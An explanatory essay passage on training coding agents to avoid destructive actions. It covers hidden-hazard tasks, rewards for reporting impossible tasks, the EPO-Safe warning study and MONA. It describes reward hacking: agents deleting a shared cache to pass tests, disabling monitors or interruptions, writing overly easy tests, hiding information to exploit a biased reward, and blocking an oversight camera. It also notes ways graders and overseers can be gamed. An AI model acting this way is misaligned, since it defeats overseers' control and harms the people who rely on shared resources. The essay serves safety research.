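It is unclear how much of the gain came from the new reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the same training for an earlier model, which scored 0.75. The two models before it scored 0.66 and 0.70, so the score rose about as much with this training as it had between those two models. Successive models also differ in many other ways, so a better test would train two copies of one model, one with the simulated user and one without.

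The training may also protect only edits, since a model can learn to leave a user's paragraph alone without learning to check who owns a virtual machine. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly worse than its predecessor on a similar test, and according to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), its rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulation was 0.019 per cent, up from 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5. If OpenAI gave Sol the same training, it wasn't enough to offset whatever made the newer model more destructive.

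### Hidden hazards and safe examples

After the incident with the remote connection and the cryptocurrency mining, ROME's team built training tasks with hidden hazards. Each request looks ordinary, but completing it in the obvious way would cause harm that the request doesn't mention. The team also prepared example solutions that complete the tasks safely.

Group-relative training works by trial and error, so it can't reinforce a safe method that the model never finds. Example solutions let the model learn that method by imitation. For the coding agent, an example might show it listing the jobs that use the cache, leaving the cache alone, and compressing its own files to free space.

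But the designers still have to anticipate the hazard. An agent that has seen many examples about caches and passwords might learn to check who depends on a resource before changing it, or it might only learn to be careful with caches and passwords. Developers could find out which by leaving one kind of hazard, such as stopping a monitor, out of the training data and then testing the agent on it.

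### Rewarding an agent for stopping

On an impossible task, careful attempts earn no reward, and only a forbidden method can pass. OpenAI says it tries to fix faulty training tasks, but the scale of its runs and unstable infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. It is therefore expanding graders that also assess how an agent worked and reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

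Suppose a grader gives 0.5 for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, and in a group of eight rollouts, two report the problem and six keep failing. Each report gets an advantage of +1.73, whereas without the new reward all eight rollouts would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. As reporting becomes more common, fewer rollouts go on to search for a forbidden method.

Rewarding honest reports doesn't remove the gain from cheating. If one rollout passes by deleting the cache and the other seven report the problem, the first scores 1 and the others score 0.5 each. The deleting rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the others had scored 0. To remove the gain, the grader also has to detect the deletion and score it below an honest report.

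The grader also cannot reward every refusal. If stopping always earned 0.5, the agent would earn more by abandoning any task it expected to pass less than half the time. The grader therefore needs information about which tasks are actually impossible. Developers can provide this by breaking some tasks on purpose, but the agent may then learn to recognize only the kinds of fault they plant.

Telling agents that they may quit also helps. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 language models with simulated tools. Explicit instructions to quit when uncertain raised the average safety score by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 3, and by 0.64 for the proprietary models. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 on average. The study changed only the prompt, so it shows that models can often tell when to stop, but it doesn't show what happens when training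 rewards them for stopping.

OpenAI's plan also includes earlier training on the risks of destructive actions and unauthorized access, wider use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour, and clear thresholds for intervening in a training run. OpenAI says it is already incorporating many of these advances into its next generation of models, but it hasn't published the separate effect of the stopping rewards. GPT-6 Astra's much lower rates of destructive action suggest that some of OpenAI's recent training carries over to new situations, although the UK AI Security Institute still found Astra attacking simulated targets outside its task.

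Mowshowitz objects to relying on such repairs. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, he accepts that fixing problems as they appear can work if it reveals the underlying cause, but says a developer who keeps patching each new symptom is "sitting on a time bomb". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI treats the problem as mostly prosaic. The objection is stronger if the model is reward-seeking than if it has only picked up narrow habits.

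### Learning rules from one-bit warnings

An agent could also work out what is dangerous from unexplained warnings. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, tests a method called EPO-Safe. A language model plans its actions in a gridworld and receives the visible reward, plus a single bit at each step that shows whether the action was dangerous. After a few episodes, the model reviews what happened and writes rules that go into its instructions for the next round, without any change to its weights.

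Gallego used five of the puzzles that Leike and colleagues built, with three rounds of three episodes each. One comparison method reviewed only the visible reward, and another kept a fixed prompt. The table gives the median over three runs of the hidden score, which measures what the designers wanted.

| Puzzle | Claude Sonnet 4.6: fixed prompt | Reward only | EPO-Safe | Gemini 3 Flash: fixed prompt | Reward only | EPO-Safe |
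|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Box that can get stuck | 38 | 35 | 43 | 35 | 35 | 43 |
| Off-switch | 38 | 38 | 42 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Absent supervisor | 17 | 17 | 25 | 17 | 41 | 41 |
| Boat race | 20 | −10 | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Whisky | −4 | 44 | 44 | −4 | 44 | 44 |

EPO-Safe matched or beat reward-only reflection in every row. It could produce quite precise rules, such as a warning that certain squares were dangerous only when entered from the north. The paper's text gives a higher score of 41 for Claude with the absent supervisor, but that is the best of the three runs rather than the median.

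Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. The boat race supports this, because Claude started with a safe route and switched to a harmful one after reflecting on reward. But in the whisky puzzle, reward-only reflection raised the score from −4 to 44, because drinking the whisky also greatly reduced the visible reward. Reflecting on reward can therefore make an agent safer when the harmful action also lowers the reward, and less safe when it doesn't.

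The method also worked in text versions of the puzzles, including a database migration and a software release. By the second round, neither model triggered a warning in any of the five scenarios.

When Gallego added false warnings to half of the safe steps, Claude's scores fell by 15 per cent on average, but on the absent supervisor task the score fell from 41 to 17. The experiment didn't test missed warnings, which matter more for traps. An agent that empties the cache and receives no warning may write down that emptying it is safe. People can easily inspect and correct the rules the agent writes, but even a perfect warning arrives after the action, so the agent may have to destroy something before it can learn a rule from experience.

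### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

All these methods leave the agent free to take a step now to gain reward later, including a step that disables oversight. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, removes the incentive to do this.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows in the episode. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the future:

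$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \ge 0}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + A(s_t,a_t)$$

$A(s_t,a_t)$ is the approval. The overseer has to judge the action in advance, without waiting to see how it turns out.

In the earlier 20-step task, disabling interruptions raised the agent's expected return from 0.36 to 0.95. Under MONA, the step that disables them earns no immediate task reward, and the reward for finishing the task comes too late to count towards it. Training therefore reinforces that step only if the overseer approves of it. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if the overseer thinks each step is worth taking.

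The same change removes a reason to protect the cache. Suppose emptying it earns the agent 1 now but lowers its reward by 0.2 on each of its next ten tasks. An agent that counted all later rewards without discounting would lose 1 overall, so it would leave the cache alone. If MONA treats each task as one step, emptying the cache earns 1 and the later losses don't count. The overseer then has to give emptying the cache at least 1 less approval than an honest failure.

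Smaller steps help because, if each command is a separate step, the delete command gets no credit for the passing tests that follow. The agent then gets no task reward for either emptying the cache or keeping it, so even mild disapproval from the overseer is enough to deter it from deleting the files. But an overseer who doesn't know that other people use the cache might well approve of the deletion.

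Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, the overseer judged the tests themselves, and the model didn't learn this trick.
- **Reviewing loans.** Ordinary training taught a language model to hide information in an intermediate text so that its later decision could exploit a biased reward. MONA prevented this too.
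- **Avoiding a camera.** In a gridworld, an agent had to push a box into a hole, and a camera was supposed to stop it from adding more. The ordinary agent blocked the camera with a box and carried on, while the MONA agent did the job as intended.

The camera experiment is the closest match to a coding agent that stops its monitor. It supports the central claim that an agent need not learn to disable oversight if training never credits that act with its later benefit. But the gridworld is tiny, and the language-model tasks had only two steps each, far fewer than a coding agent takes over several hours.

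MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. If one command both stops the monitor and produces a passing result, the agent receives the reward immediately. Developers can choose shorter steps, but the overseer then has more of them to judge and may learn less from each about the overall plan. MONA also doesn't fit plain group-relative training, which applies one score to a whole rollout, so developers would have to score each step separately.

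Relying on approval can also reduce performance. A MONA agent can't learn a multi-step strategy unless the overseer sees the point of each step, whereas an ordinary agent can discover a strategy that nobody understands and keep it because it works. This could be a serious loss for a game-playing program, but on a shared server people would have forbidden some of the lost strategies anyway.

If the overseer is a language model, training may favour explanations that persuade it over commands that are safe. If the overseer raises its approval after seeing good results, later rewards can again affect the rewards for earlier steps. For example, if it approved of stopping the monitor because more tests then passed, the agent would regain the incentive MONA was designed to remove.
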